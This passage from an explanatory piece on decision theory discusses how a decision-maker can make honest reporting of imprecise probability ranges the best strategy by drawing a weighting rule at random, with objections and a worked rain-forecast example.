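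The decision-maker can prevent this by drawing the rule at random after the report and telling the forecaster only how likely each rule is. Suppose the rule puts a weight w on the lower end of the range and 1 - w on the upper end, and any w from 0 to 1 can be drawn. An honest report of 0.5 to 0.7 leads to the action that suits the probability 0.5w + 0.7(1 - w). Any other range gives the same probability for at most one value of w, so the forecaster expects to do worse by reporting it. This works only if each probability has its own best action, as when the decision is how much of something to buy.

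The scheme doesn't tell the decision-maker which weights are right, and Singh and colleagues treat that as a subjective choice. Using a fixed weighting amounts to acting on a single probability, so Elga's objection to the midpoint also applies. But the forecaster doesn't have to discard any uncertainty, and several decision-makers could use the same forecast in different ways. Some information is still lost, because Singh and colleagues count two sets as the same forecast if they have the same weighted averages. A report that p is either 0.4 or 0.6 is therefore equivalent to a report that p is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, although E-admissibility distinguishes them.

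The scheme also relies on the forecaster valuing the payment by the decision-maker's weights. Suppose the decision-maker draws w uniformly from 0 to 1, chooses a number between 0 and 1, and loses the square of that number's distance from the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A forecaster who cares only about the lowest expected payment does best to report exactly 0.5. The decision-maker's lowest expected payoff is then -0.25, compared with about -0.263 if the forecaster reports the honest range.
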